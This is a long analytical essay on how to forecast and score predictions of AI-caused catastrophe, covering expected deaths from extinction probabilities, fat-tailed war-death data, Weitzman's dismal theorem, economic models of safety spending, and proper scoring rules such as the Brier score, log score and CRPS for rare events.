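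The rule minimises average cost, but people may also care about other things. Stephenson gives an example with 30 daily forecasts of a freeze that occurs one day in 30, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. Average losses are lowest when the forecasting system raises false alarms on 8% of the days without a freeze. For someone who mainly wants to avoid an extremely large total loss, the best rate is 23%. Such caution lowers the threshold for acting, but the user still needs only a probability.

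### Extinction as a bounded loss

The 2022 tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so extinction would kill all of them or all but a few thousand. Because deaths can't exceed the population, Taleb's ratio of average harm to the threshold could be at most 1.0000006, whatever the tail index.

The superforecasters' median of 0.38% therefore implies about 31 million expected deaths among people now alive, and the AI experts' 3% implies about 246 million. The eightfold gap comes entirely from the probabilities, because extinction would kill the same number of people now alive whichever forecast is used.

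The ceiling helps less at lower thresholds. A catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity could kill up to ten times that many. Suppose deaths above the threshold follow a power law, and count any toll larger than the world's population as the death of everyone. The ratio becomes

1 + (1 − 10^(1−α)) / (α − 1).

| Tail index (α) | Ratio with no ceiling | Ratio with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
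| 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | Infinite | 5.3 |

The ceiling reduces the ratio of expected harm between a forecaster who believes α = 1.1 and one who believes α = 2 from 5.5 to 1.6. That difference is still enough to change some decisions, but superforecasters and experts differ by more than that on the probability.

### War deaths and the remote ceiling

Taleb answers the argument from population by saying that many variables with a "remote ceiling", including the number of victims of a catastrophe, are in practice treated as open-ended. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) supports this with a study of 565 armed conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. After scaling the deaths to today's population, Cirillo and Taleb estimated a tail index of about 0.63. Taken literally, that makes the average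 death toll infinite, which is impossible.

Their solution was to stretch the scale. If *N* is the world's population (7.2 billion in 2015) and *y* is the number of deaths, they replaced *y* with approximately

*z* = −*N* ln(1 − *y*/*N*).

For a war that kills 10 million people, *z* is about 10.01 million. For one that kills half of humanity, *z* is 5 billion, and for one that kills 99%, it is 33 billion. Because *z* has no upper limit, Cirillo and Taleb could fit a standard fat-tailed distribution to it and then convert the result back into deaths. This gave a finite average, which they call the shadow mean. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, it was 36.9 million, about twice the historical average of 17.7 million. Increasing the ceiling to 9 billion raised the shadow mean only to 40.4 million. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the true average at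 at least three times the observed one.

The war study shows that, at ordinary thresholds, a probability isn't enough to act on even when the death toll has a ceiling. The shadow mean for conflicts above 145,000 deaths is about 250 times that threshold.

Extinction is different because it is the maximum possible death toll. Treating deaths as unlimited works well when they are a small fraction of the world's population, and no conflict in the data killed more than 19% of it. Above that level, the shape of the curve comes from the formula rather than from data. On the stretched scale, the death of everyone corresponds to infinity, so the fitted distribution gives it a probability of zero. Cirillo and Taleb's method is a good way to estimate the average size of a war, but it can't replace a forecast of extinction.

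### Losses that come in degrees

A policymaker worried about AI also has to consider catastrophes that stop short of extinction. The superforecasters gave a median probability of 2.13% to a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity. Subtracting their median for extinction leaves roughly 1.75% for those short of extinction, though subtracting medians is only approximate. These lesser catastrophes would account for between 14 million and 143 million expected deaths, depending on their severity. Extinction accounts for another 31 million, so the lesser catastrophes make up between under a third and over four-fifths of the total. Even if the extinction forecast is enough to estimate deaths from extinction, it may miss most of the expected deaths from AI.

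Lasting loss of human control is harder still, because it has no natural unit of harm. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, like Bostrom's, covers more than extinction, and Hadshar lists Ord's estimate of 10% for AI by 2120 beside the superforecasters' 0.38%. People might lose control of their future and live comfortably, or they might live under a permanent tyranny. Suppose two forecasters each give a 10% chance to a lasting loss of control. The first thinks it would on average be a tenth as bad as extinction, and the second thinks nine-tenths. Their forecasts are identical, but the first expects as much harm as from a 1% chance of extinction, and the second as much as from a 9% chance. If some of these futures are worse than extinction, the expected harm could even exceed that from a 10% chance of extinction.

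The cost–loss rule still works when the loss varies, provided the decision maker knows the average loss when the event happens. The threshold is then *C* divided by that average. If the loss from extinction is measured in present deaths, the average is the number of people alive. For loss of control, somebody has to estimate the average, and a yes-or-no forecast contains no information about it.

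Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points to Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill, who stress that extinction could prevent trillions of future lives. Counting one trillion of them as equal to present lives raises the expected loss from 31 million lives to 3.8 billion, about 120 times as many, and lowers the threshold for action by the same factor. Whether to count future lives is mainly a question of what matters, so people who answer it differently can apply different values of *L* to the same forecast, just as two users of a weather forecast do. However, the number of possible future people has no firm upper limit, so including them removes the ceiling on losses that made extinction a simple case.

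### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists have debated how unlimited losses affect decisions. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in a future that might be ruined. An extra unit is worth more to people who have little. In the standard formula, its value is *c*^(−η), where *c* is future consumption as a fraction of today's and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a unit is worth 100 times as much to a society that has lost nine-tenths of its consumption as it is today.

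Let *c* = *e*^(−*s*), so that *s* measures the scale of the disaster and the value of an extra unit is *e*^(η*s*). If *s* follows a bell curve with a known spread, the probability of large disasters falls fast enough to keep the average value of an extra unit finite. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Allowing for that uncertainty gives *s* a distribution with a power-law tail, in which the probability of a disaster of scale *s* shrinks roughly like *s*^(−*m*), where *m* grows with the number of observations. The value of an extra unit grows exponentially with *s*, which is eventually faster than any power of *s*, so its average is infinite for any finite number of observations.

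To get a usable number, Weitzman set a floor under consumption, below which society dies. The floor depends on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of dying. If η is 2, the floor is about 1% of present consumption when people value survival at 100 times annual consumption, and about 0.1% when they value it at 1,000 times. The "dismal theorem" states that the price of a guaranteed future unit of consumption rises without limit as the value placed on survival rises.

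Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the theorem depends on unbounded losses. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is 10^(−1,000,000). Real societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive, so the loss must be finite. Nordhaus also showed that fat tails alone aren't enough for the theorem to hold. In a simplified version, the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to *c*^*k*, and expected loss is finite whenever *k* + 2 exceeds the measure of risk aversion. For example, expected loss is finite when *k* is 1.5 and risk aversion is 2.5, but infinite when *k* is 1 and risk aversion is 3.5.

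Weitzman had anticipated the demand for a bound. He argued in his 2009 paper that imposing one leaves "uncomfortably big numbers whose exact value depends nonrobustly upon artificial constraints", and that the only legitimate way to avoid this is to have strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage.

Under the cost–loss rule, if *L* is infinite, the threshold *C*/*L* is zero, and any finite cost is justified whether the forecast is 10% or 10^(−20). The forecast's accuracy then makes no difference to the decision. Nordhaus is right that this is a poor guide to action. With a finite *L*, some probabilities are too small to justify the cost, and a forecast can help to establish whether the risk is above the threshold. If *L* counts only the deaths of people now alive, the world's population bounds it, which is the kind of prior knowledge Weitzman asked for. If *L* includes the value of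 the whole human future, Weitzman's complaint stands, because reasonable people could set bounds that differ by many orders of magnitude.

### The level of a risk and the reduction an action buys

The rule so far assumes that protection works completely. Most precautions only lower the probability, so they are worth taking if the reduction, rather than the original probability, exceeds *C*/*L*. Spending that cuts a 10% risk to 9.99% reduces the risk by less than spending that cuts a 0.38% risk to 0.3%. The original probability only limits how large the reduction can be. Hadshar notes that if nothing can be done about AI risk, it doesn't matter whether the risk is high or low. Nordhaus makes a similar criticism of the dismal theorem, which doesn't include policies. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, they shouldn't affect which policy is chosen, however much they add to expected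 harm.

When an action would remove the whole risk, only the size of the risk matters. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether a benevolent planner should allow the development of AI that would raise economic growth to 30% a year but might cause extinction as soon as it took over. Under their baseline assumptions, the planner should allow it only if the probability of extinction is below 0.28%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% both exceed that limit. The comparison is loose, because the forecasts allow for the possibility that such AI never arrives. But a binary forecast can settle this decision, and the superforecasters' figure is close enough to the limit that a small error could reverse the answer.

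Jones assumes instead that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In the model's baseline case, the risk without any spending is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Jones values an American life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. If the risk is 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%.

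Jones's equation also shows how much the 2022 forecasts leave undecided. The table applies those forecasts as if the entire risk fell at the end of the next ten years, and keeps the other baseline values.

| Share of the risk that spending could remove | Best annual spending if the risk is 0.38% | Best annual spending if the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | Nothing | 20% of GDP |
| Half | 5% of GDP | 27% of GDP |
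| All | 13% of GDP | 34% of GDP |

The probability and the removable share enter the equation only as a product, so doubling one has the same effect as doubling the other. Forecasters have spent far more effort on the probability. The probability still matters, because the best policy is to spend nothing when the removable part of the risk is below about 0.12%, and the superforecasters' estimate for extinction by 2050 was only 0.03%. At that level, even if spending could remove the entire risk, future generations would have to count for about three times as much as a person's own remaining life before any spending was worthwhile. These results depend heavily on the assumed effectiveness of spending, for which Jones has no direct evidence.

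The tournament's participants seem to have recognised that extra money isn't always best spent on the largest risk. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI, but they assigned AI the largest share of an additional $10,000. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, they gave nuclear weapons the largest share in their final answers. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin. Another possible reason is that they considered AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

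Even proponents of forecasting tournaments accept that a government often can't decide what to do from a probability alone. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call the tournaments "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts of existential risk". They want forecasters to estimate both how large the danger is and how much each proposed measure would reduce it, which requires forecasting what would happen with and without the measure.

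## How scoring rules treat very small probabilities

In Growiec and Prettner's model, the planner's decision depended on whether the risk of extinction was above 0.28%. In Jones's, spending became worthwhile once the removable part of the risk passed about 0.12%. Forecasts that inform such decisions must be right to within a fraction of a percentage point. The Brier score squares the error, and the square of a small fraction is tiny, so a very small probability can be wrong by a factor of a hundred with little effect on the score. The log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalises the same mistake much more heavily.

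### A hundredfold disagreement

Suppose some kind of event has a true rate of 1%. An accurate forecaster says 1% every time, and a low forecaster says 0.01%. From the algebra for the Brier score, the low forecaster's expected score is worse by (0.0001 − 0.01)², or about 0.000098. Under the log score the expected gap is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.0461 − 0.0099 = 0.0362.

The two rules use different units, so these gaps are hard to interpret without comparing them with the effect of luck. If the gap on a single question has mean *d* and standard deviation *s*, the average gap over *n* independent questions has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. *d* equals two standard errors when *n* = 4*s*²/*d*².

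| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Low forecaster's lead if the event doesn't happen | 0.0001 | 0.00995 |
| Accurate forecaster's lead if it does | 0.0197 | 4.605 |
| Accurate forecaster's expected lead per question | 0.000098 | 0.0362 |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 0.00197 | 0.459 |
| Questions needed for two standard errors | 1,616 | 644 |

The log score needs fewer questions because the accurate forecaster can still lead when fewer events happen than expected. Under the Brier score, the accurate forecaster leads only if the event happens on more than 0.505% of questions, which is halfway between the two forecasts. Under the log score, the threshold is 0.216%.

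For the first 198 questions, the choice of rule doesn't affect who is ahead. The low forecaster leads under both rules until an event happens, and a single event puts the accurate forecaster ahead under both. There is an even chance of no event in 69 questions. On a question that comes only once, the low forecaster has a 99% chance of finishing ahead. Finishing ahead that way is very weak evidence of skill, because the low forecaster gave "no event" only 1.01 times the probability that the accurate forecaster did.

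Nobody has 644 independent questions about AI catastrophe. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions on all subjects, and asking about the same catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100 does not give three independent tests. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's early results, individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that always predicted no change. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, none of which occurred.

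A hundredfold gap can also come from the way an organiser combines forecasts. If two people each say 1%, averaging their forecasts gives 1%, but multiplying their odds gives about 0.01%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that averaging is right when each number describes a different possible case and only one case applies. Multiplying is right when the two people started from even odds and then saw independent evidence. An organiser who didn't know which of these conditions held would need as many resolved questions as in the table to choose between the methods by their scores.

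### Scoring rules as averages over decisions

*The problem with the Brier score* (2004) considers an event with a true probability of one in ten. One forecaster calls it impossible and another gives it a one-in-four chance. The Brier score favours the first, whose squared error relative to the true probability is 0.01, compared with 0.0225 for the second. The paper calls this ranking plainly wrong and concludes that the Brier score can't be trusted to choose between forecasts. The log score reverses the ranking, since the first forecaster's expected penalty is infinite. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) addresses the same choice of score for rare earthquakes. It explains that the Brier score depends on the absolute difference between two forecasts and the log score on their relative difference, and suggests the log score for alarm systems in which overconfidence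 could lead to deaths.

A result that the statistician Mark Schervish published in 1989 makes this less a matter of intuition. It builds on the cost–loss rule, under which someone pays for protection when the forecast *p* exceeds a threshold *c*, the cost of protection as a share of the loss. Set the loss at 1. A user who protects needlessly wastes *c*. One who is caught unprotected loses 1 when protection would have cost *c*, so the avoidable loss is 1 − *c*. Now add up these avoidable losses over users with every threshold from 0 to 1, giving each threshold the same weight of 2:

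if the event happens, 2∫(1 − *c*) d*c* from *p* to 1 = (1 − *p*)²

if it doesn't, 2∫*c* d*c* from 0 to *p* = *p*².

This is the Brier score. If the weight is 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) instead, the same sum gives the log score:

if the event happens, ∫(1/*c*) d*c* from *p* to 1 = −ln *p*

if it doesn't, ∫1/(1 − *c*) d*c* from 0 to *p* = −ln(1 − *p*).

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the general result that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of losses at different decision thresholds. Choosing a proper rule therefore means choosing which decisions count most. The rule is strictly proper if almost every threshold has some weight.

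In the one-in-ten example, a forecast of zero leads people with thresholds below 10% to go without protection they should have bought. A forecast of 25% leads people with thresholds between 10% and 25% to buy protection they shouldn't have. The second range is wider, so its total losses are larger when all thresholds are weighted evenly. The Brier score therefore ranks the forecast of zero higher, which is right for users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 but wrong for people guarding against disasters, whose thresholds are mostly near zero.

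The forecasts of 1% and 0.01% lead to different decisions only when the threshold lies between them. The data-centre operator with a threshold of 0.2% would buy the backup cooling system after the first forecast but not after the second. The Brier score weights all thresholds evenly, so those below 1% get 1% of the weight. The log score's total weight is infinite, so their share can't be given as a percentage, but the score gives slightly more weight to thresholds from 0.01% to 1% than to those from 1% to 50%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes this as emphasising rare decisions with serious consequences. The thresholds in Jones's model and in Growiec and Prettner's fall in the range that the log score emphasises and to which the Brier score gives almost no weight.

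A scorer can also look at each threshold separately. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) assessed thunderstorm forecasts for Australia's weather bureau with Murphy diagrams, which plot a forecaster's performance at every decision threshold. Users can find their own threshold on the plot without accepting anyone else's weighting of the thresholds. For AI catastrophe questions, a diagram covering 0.01% to 1% would be more useful than a Brier score, but it wouldn't remove the shortage of data. At a threshold of 0.2%, separating the two forecasters by two standard errors would take about 620 questions.

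### The proposal to use log scores

Karger and colleagues recommended log scoring for existential-risk tournaments in 2022, arguing that it is more sensitive to differences in accuracy at low probabilities and gives forecasters better reasons to avoid the mistakes that matter most. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens takes the maximum penalty under the Brier score but can recover on later questions, whereas the log score's penalty is infinite and cannot be offset.

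In the 2022 tournament, several superforecasters gave extinction a probability of exactly zero. Under the log score, a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens, so one careless zero can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts. An organiser can prevent this by setting a minimum probability, but if the minimum is 0.1%, a forecaster who believes 0.01% can't report it, and the log score becomes much less useful for very small probabilities. The minimum should therefore be well below the smallest probability that could affect a decision.

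After an extinction, nobody would be left to apply log scoring's heavy penalty for having given the event a very low probability, so the lowest forecast has the best score under either rule for as long as forecasts can be scored. Log scoring is more useful for disasters that leave survivors and for rare events that happen often enough to be counted.

### Punishing underestimation more heavily

Karger and colleagues report an argument that scoring rules should penalize underestimating an existential risk more than overestimating it, because underestimating is a much worse error. The simplest way to do this would be to multiply the Brier penalty by ten whenever the event happens, but that would make the rule improper. A forecaster who believed the probability was 1% would get the best expected score by reporting 9.2%, which would badly mislead anyone who took the forecast at face value.

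Karger and colleagues oppose such changes because they think improper rules would confuse and exasperate forecasters and damage the credibility of the research. Policymakers can instead allow for the greater harm of underestimation when they use honest forecasts to decide which risks to address. If officials ignore any risk below 1%, even one that threatens a billion lives, Karger and colleagues would rather educate the officials than inflate the forecasts. They also predict that people who see catastrophe as imminent will be the most willing to overstate its probability, and will insist that the inflated figures are their true beliefs.

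This is a strong case for proper rules, but proper rules can treat underestimation and overestimation differently. Karger and colleagues describe proper scoring as symmetric between the two, which is true of the Brier score if errors are in percentage points, but Schervish's result allows proper rules with many other patterns. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) applies this result in medicine, giving more weight to the thresholds at which doctors would act. A comparable rule for catastrophes could weight each threshold *c* in proportion to *c*^(−3/2), which grows even faster than the log score's weights as *c* approaches zero. With suitable scaling, the penalty for a forecast of *p* is √*p* if the event doesn't happen and √*p* + 1/√*p* − 2 if it does. The table gives the expected extra penalty for a wrong forecast when the true probability is 1%.

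| Forecast | Brier score | Log score | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.000025 | 0.0019 | 0.012 |
| 1.5% | 0.000025 | 0.0010 | 0.004 |
| 2% | 0.0001 | 0.0031 | 0.012 |

If the true probability is 1%, the log score penalizes a forecast of 0.5% twice as much as a forecast of 1.5%. But it penalizes doubling the true probability 1.6 times as much as halving it, while the Brier score penalizes doubling four times as much. The square-root rule penalizes doubling and halving equally, and slightly steeper weights would penalize halving more. Under all these rules, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% gets the best expected score by reporting 1%. The weights affect how imperfect forecasters rank and which errors are worth the most effort to avoid. They can't correct for officials who ignore small numbers, so Karger and colleagues' advice to educate officials still applies.

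### Getting people to state tiny probabilities

A scoring rule grades a forecaster's stated probability, but the probabilities people state for very unlikely events are unstable. Karger and colleagues cite Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people give tiny probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them and tend to ignore them otherwise. Asking about extinction may therefore inflate forecasters' estimates of it.

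The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the full report on the 2022 tournament, describes a survey of 912 college graduates. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the researchers listed ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), before asking respondents to complete the phrase "1-in-X chance". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%. If AI doesn't cause extinction, the Brier scores of the two answers about AI will differ by only 0.0004.

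The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it is unclear which caused the fall. Neither version is obviously neutral. A request for a percentage may suggest answers between 1 and 99, while a list that includes lightning deaths may suggest odds of one in hundreds of thousands or millions. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most experts already had views on the risks and superforecasters are more used to thinking about probabilities. This is plausible, but even a shift a thousandth as large would reduce the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 0.0006%, far below the thresholds in the economic models.

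The evidence that forecasters can make fine distinctions is better at somewhat higher probabilities. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to test what is lost by replacing exact percentages with coarser categories. In an account published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman said that forecasters gained the most from precision "when describing very small probabilities", and gave 5% versus 2% as an example of a difference that matters to policy. Skill at that level doesn't show that anyone can tell 0.1% from 0.01%.

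Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, described two tests the institute planned to give top forecasters. One would check whether their judgments of tiny probabilities contradicted each other, and the other would use simulated worlds in which the researchers knew the right answers. The institute was also trying out comparisons with familiar dangers, such as asking whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. A reader suggested asking for the order of magnitude and then a more exact figure. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez a year later, the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, still considered the problem unsolved.

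Morris explains that the answer matters for policy because some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't distinguish 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat the smaller figure as the larger. The reader who suggested orders of magnitude objected that the mistakes are probably mostly in one direction. People who believe 0.000001% may often say 0.001% because that already sounds negligible, but the reverse should be rare. If so, raising every tiny forecast would exaggerate the risks further.

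Organisers can detect some forecasting errors immediately, without waiting for outcomes. Karger and colleagues warn that people sometimes give a war in the next three years a lower probability than a war in one of those years. It is also contradictory to give extinction from AI a higher probability than extinction from all causes. But a forecaster can avoid such contradictions and still give a probability that is a thousand times too high.

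### Contests with one winner

In most competitions, forecasters want to beat one another rather than get the best expected score, so even a proper scoring rule can reward exaggeration. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely and faces a rival who will say 90%. Reporting above 90% instead of an honest 80% raises the forecaster's chance of winning from 20% to 80%, because the higher report wins if the event happens and the honest one wins only if it doesn't.

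When only the best score wins a prize, forecasters have an incentive to understate the probability of rare events. Suppose a contest has 20 independent questions, each with a true probability of 1%, and every other entrant answers 1%. Someone who answers zero to every question will win if none of the events happens, which has a probability of 82%. Log scoring doesn't remove this incentive, because an entrant with an infinitely bad score loses only the prize, as does one with a score slightly worse than the winner's.

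The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, run by the data-science platform Kaggle, modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest cannot always make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy if it picks its winner without randomness. They propose a lottery in which a better score relative to the other entrants gives a better chance of winning. With two entrants and the Brier score, each starts with a 50% chance, and that chance shifts by half the difference between their scores, in favour of the entrant with the better score.

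This restores the incentive to report honestly, but it barely rewards accuracy about rare events. If the true probability is 1%, a forecaster who says 1% would beat one who says 0.01% on a single question with a probability of 50.005%. Witkowski and colleagues also propose holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of questions grows, but the accurate forecaster in this example would need about 400 million questions to build a lead of two standard errors.

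Adding questions to an ordinary forecasting contest doesn't guarantee honesty. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) study a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and faces rivals who know nothing and say about 50%. With at least 32 questions and true probabilities of 90%, the expert is more likely to win by saying 70% than by saying something close to 90%. This lowers the expert's average score but makes it less likely that bad luck will erase a comfortable lead. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will be roughly honest if both have a real chance of winning and neither knows what the other will report.

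Organisers could avoid the problem by paying all forecasters according to their own scores, but the payments would have to be large to encourage careful work on rare events. At $1,000 per point of Brier score, a forecaster who replaced 0.01% with the correct 1% would earn an average of 10 cents more per question.

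## Forecasting and scoring whole distributions

Taleb complained that a single probability leaves out how bad a disaster would be, and Tetlock and colleagues accepted that tail risks call for forecasts of whole distributions. Meteorologists and economists already have rules for scoring such forecasts. The rules work well in the middle of a distribution, where outcomes are plentiful, but much less well in the far tail.

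### Asking for a distribution

An organiser can fix the probabilities and let forecasters choose the amounts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, usually asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, meaning the amounts that the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Alternatively, the organiser can fix the amounts, say $1 billion and $10 billion, and ask for the chance of exceeding each. People may give inconsistent answers in the two formats. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) measured this in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* by having participants answer the same questions in both formats.

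Three percentiles don't fully specify a distribution, so the panel's researchers fit a standard curve to each person's answers. They use a beta distribution if the outcome has both a minimum and a maximum, and a gamma distribution if it has only one of them. They warn that the results may be less reliable below the 25th percentile and above the 75th, where the curve is an extrapolation.

The estimated chance of very large losses can depend more on the curve fitted to a forecaster's answers than on the answers themselves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, experts forecast the cybercrime losses that would be reported to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is rapid. Their median forecast was $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. If one forecaster gave those two figures, a gamma distribution fitted to them would have a thin tail, with a chance of less than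 one in 100,000 that losses exceed $300 billion. With a power law fitted to the same figures, the chance would be about one in 70.

To combine forecasters, the panel averages their distributions, so the group's chance of exceeding any threshold is the average of the individual chances. Metaculus also averages numeric forecasts, but takes the median for yes-or-no questions. If one forecaster in a hundred gives a 20% chance to damage above $1 trillion and the others give practically none, the average is 0.2% and the median is practically zero. Averaging therefore preserves the fattest tail in the group, whether it comes from insight or carelessness. The panel's researchers also acknowledge that averaging the distributions of well-calibrated forecasters produces a combined forecast that isn't well calibrated.

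### Adding up Brier scores

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades a whole distribution against the value that occurred. Let *P*(*z*) be the forecast chance that the outcome exceeds *z*, and let *o*(*z*) be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Then

CRPS = ∫ (*P*(*z*) − *o*(*z*))² d*z*, over all values of *z*.

For a threshold *z*, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no) is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome exceed *z*?" *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. Lower scores are better.

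Suppose two forecasters predict the damage from next year's costliest AI incident. They agree about small incidents, but the second forecast has a much fatter tail. The table shows each forecaster's probabilities that the damage will exceed six thresholds, each ten times the last. For two possible outcomes, it also shows the squared differences between those probabilities and the result at each threshold (1 if the damage exceeds it, 0 if not).

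| Threshold | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Gaps if damage is $40 million (first, second) | Gaps if damage is $40 billion (first, second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 95% | 95% | 0.0025, 0.0025 | 0.0025, 0.0025 |
| $10 million | 70% | 70% | 0.09, 0.09 | 0.09, 0.09 |
| $100 million | 30% | 40% | 0.09, 0.16 | 0.49, 0.36 |
| $1 billion | 5% | 20% | 0.0025, 0.04 | 0.9025, 0.64 |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 10% | 0.000001, 0.01 | 0.998, 0.81 |
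| $100 billion | 0.001% | 5% | 0.0000, 0.0025 | 0.0000, 0.0025 |
| **Total** | | | **0.185, 0.305** | **2.483, 1.905** |

These totals approximate the CRPS on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase in damage has the same width. The second forecaster scores somewhat worse in an ordinary year and better after a disaster.

On a dollar scale, the score weights each gap by the width of its band. The band from $1 million to $10 million is $9 million wide, while the band from $100 billion to $1 trillion is $900 billion wide. If the damage is $40 million, the first forecaster's score is roughly $112 million and the second's is $3.7 billion. Most of the second forecaster's penalty comes from giving a 5% chance to damage above $100 billion.

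If the table continues upwards and the second forecaster's probabilities keep halving with every tenfold increase in damage (a power law with a tail index of 0.3), the total penalty is infinite whatever happens. The squared gap falls to a quarter at each step while the band becomes ten times wider, so each band adds two and a half times as much as the one before. With a tail index between 0.5 and 1, the penalty for any one incident is finite, but its expected value is infinite even for a forecaster who knows the true distribution.

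The documentation of scoringrules, a software library, gives another formula for the CRPS: the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. If the forecast has an infinite mean, both averages are infinite and their difference is undefined. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, accordingly describe the CRPS as proper only for distributions with finite means.

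Scoring forecasts on the logarithm of damage solves this problem. If damage follows a power law, its logarithm follows an exponential distribution, which has a finite mean however small the tail index. But an error about whether damage will pass $1 million then counts as much as an error about whether it will pass $100 billion. A logarithmic scale is therefore a reasonable way to compare forecasters, but a good score on it doesn't show that someone has estimated expected harm well.

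### Putting weight on the tail

An organiser who cares mainly about disasters can multiply the squared gap at each threshold by a weight, *w*(*z*):

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ *w*(*z*)(*P*(*z*) − *o*(*z*))² d*z*.

The simplest weight is 1 above some level and 0 below it. The score stays proper because the weights depend on the threshold and not on the outcome. Scoring on a logarithmic scale is one example, equivalent to scoring in dollars with a weight proportional to 1/*z*. According to *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025), the weighted score is the most widely used of the scores that emphasize particular thresholds.

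In the example, counting only the thresholds from $1 billion upwards, the first forecaster scores 0.0025 in the ordinary year and 1.90 in the disastrous one, while the second scores 0.0525 and 1.45. If those were the only two possible outcomes, the second forecaster would have the better average when disasters came in more than 10% of years. With all six thresholds, disasters would have to come in more than 17% of years.

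*Beyond the record* (2026) uses this method to test AI weather models on events more extreme than any in the local historical record. It moves all the forecast probability below the record up to the record and leaves the tail above it unchanged. It also includes days when no record was broken, because a model that gave a high chance of a new record on those days raised a false alarm and should score worse for it.

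### The forecaster's dilemma

The public usually judges forecasters without counting the occasions when no catastrophe occurred. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later. After the 2008 financial crisis, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it. Lerch and colleagues point out that if people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy", a problem they call the forecaster's dilemma.

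The demonstration used 10,000 simulated outcomes, each drawn from a bell curve whose centre varied from case to case. The perfect forecaster knew each centre. The unconditional forecaster knew only the overall distribution of outcomes. The extremist knew each centre but always added 2.5 to it, about three times the standard deviation of the individual bell curves.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
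|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

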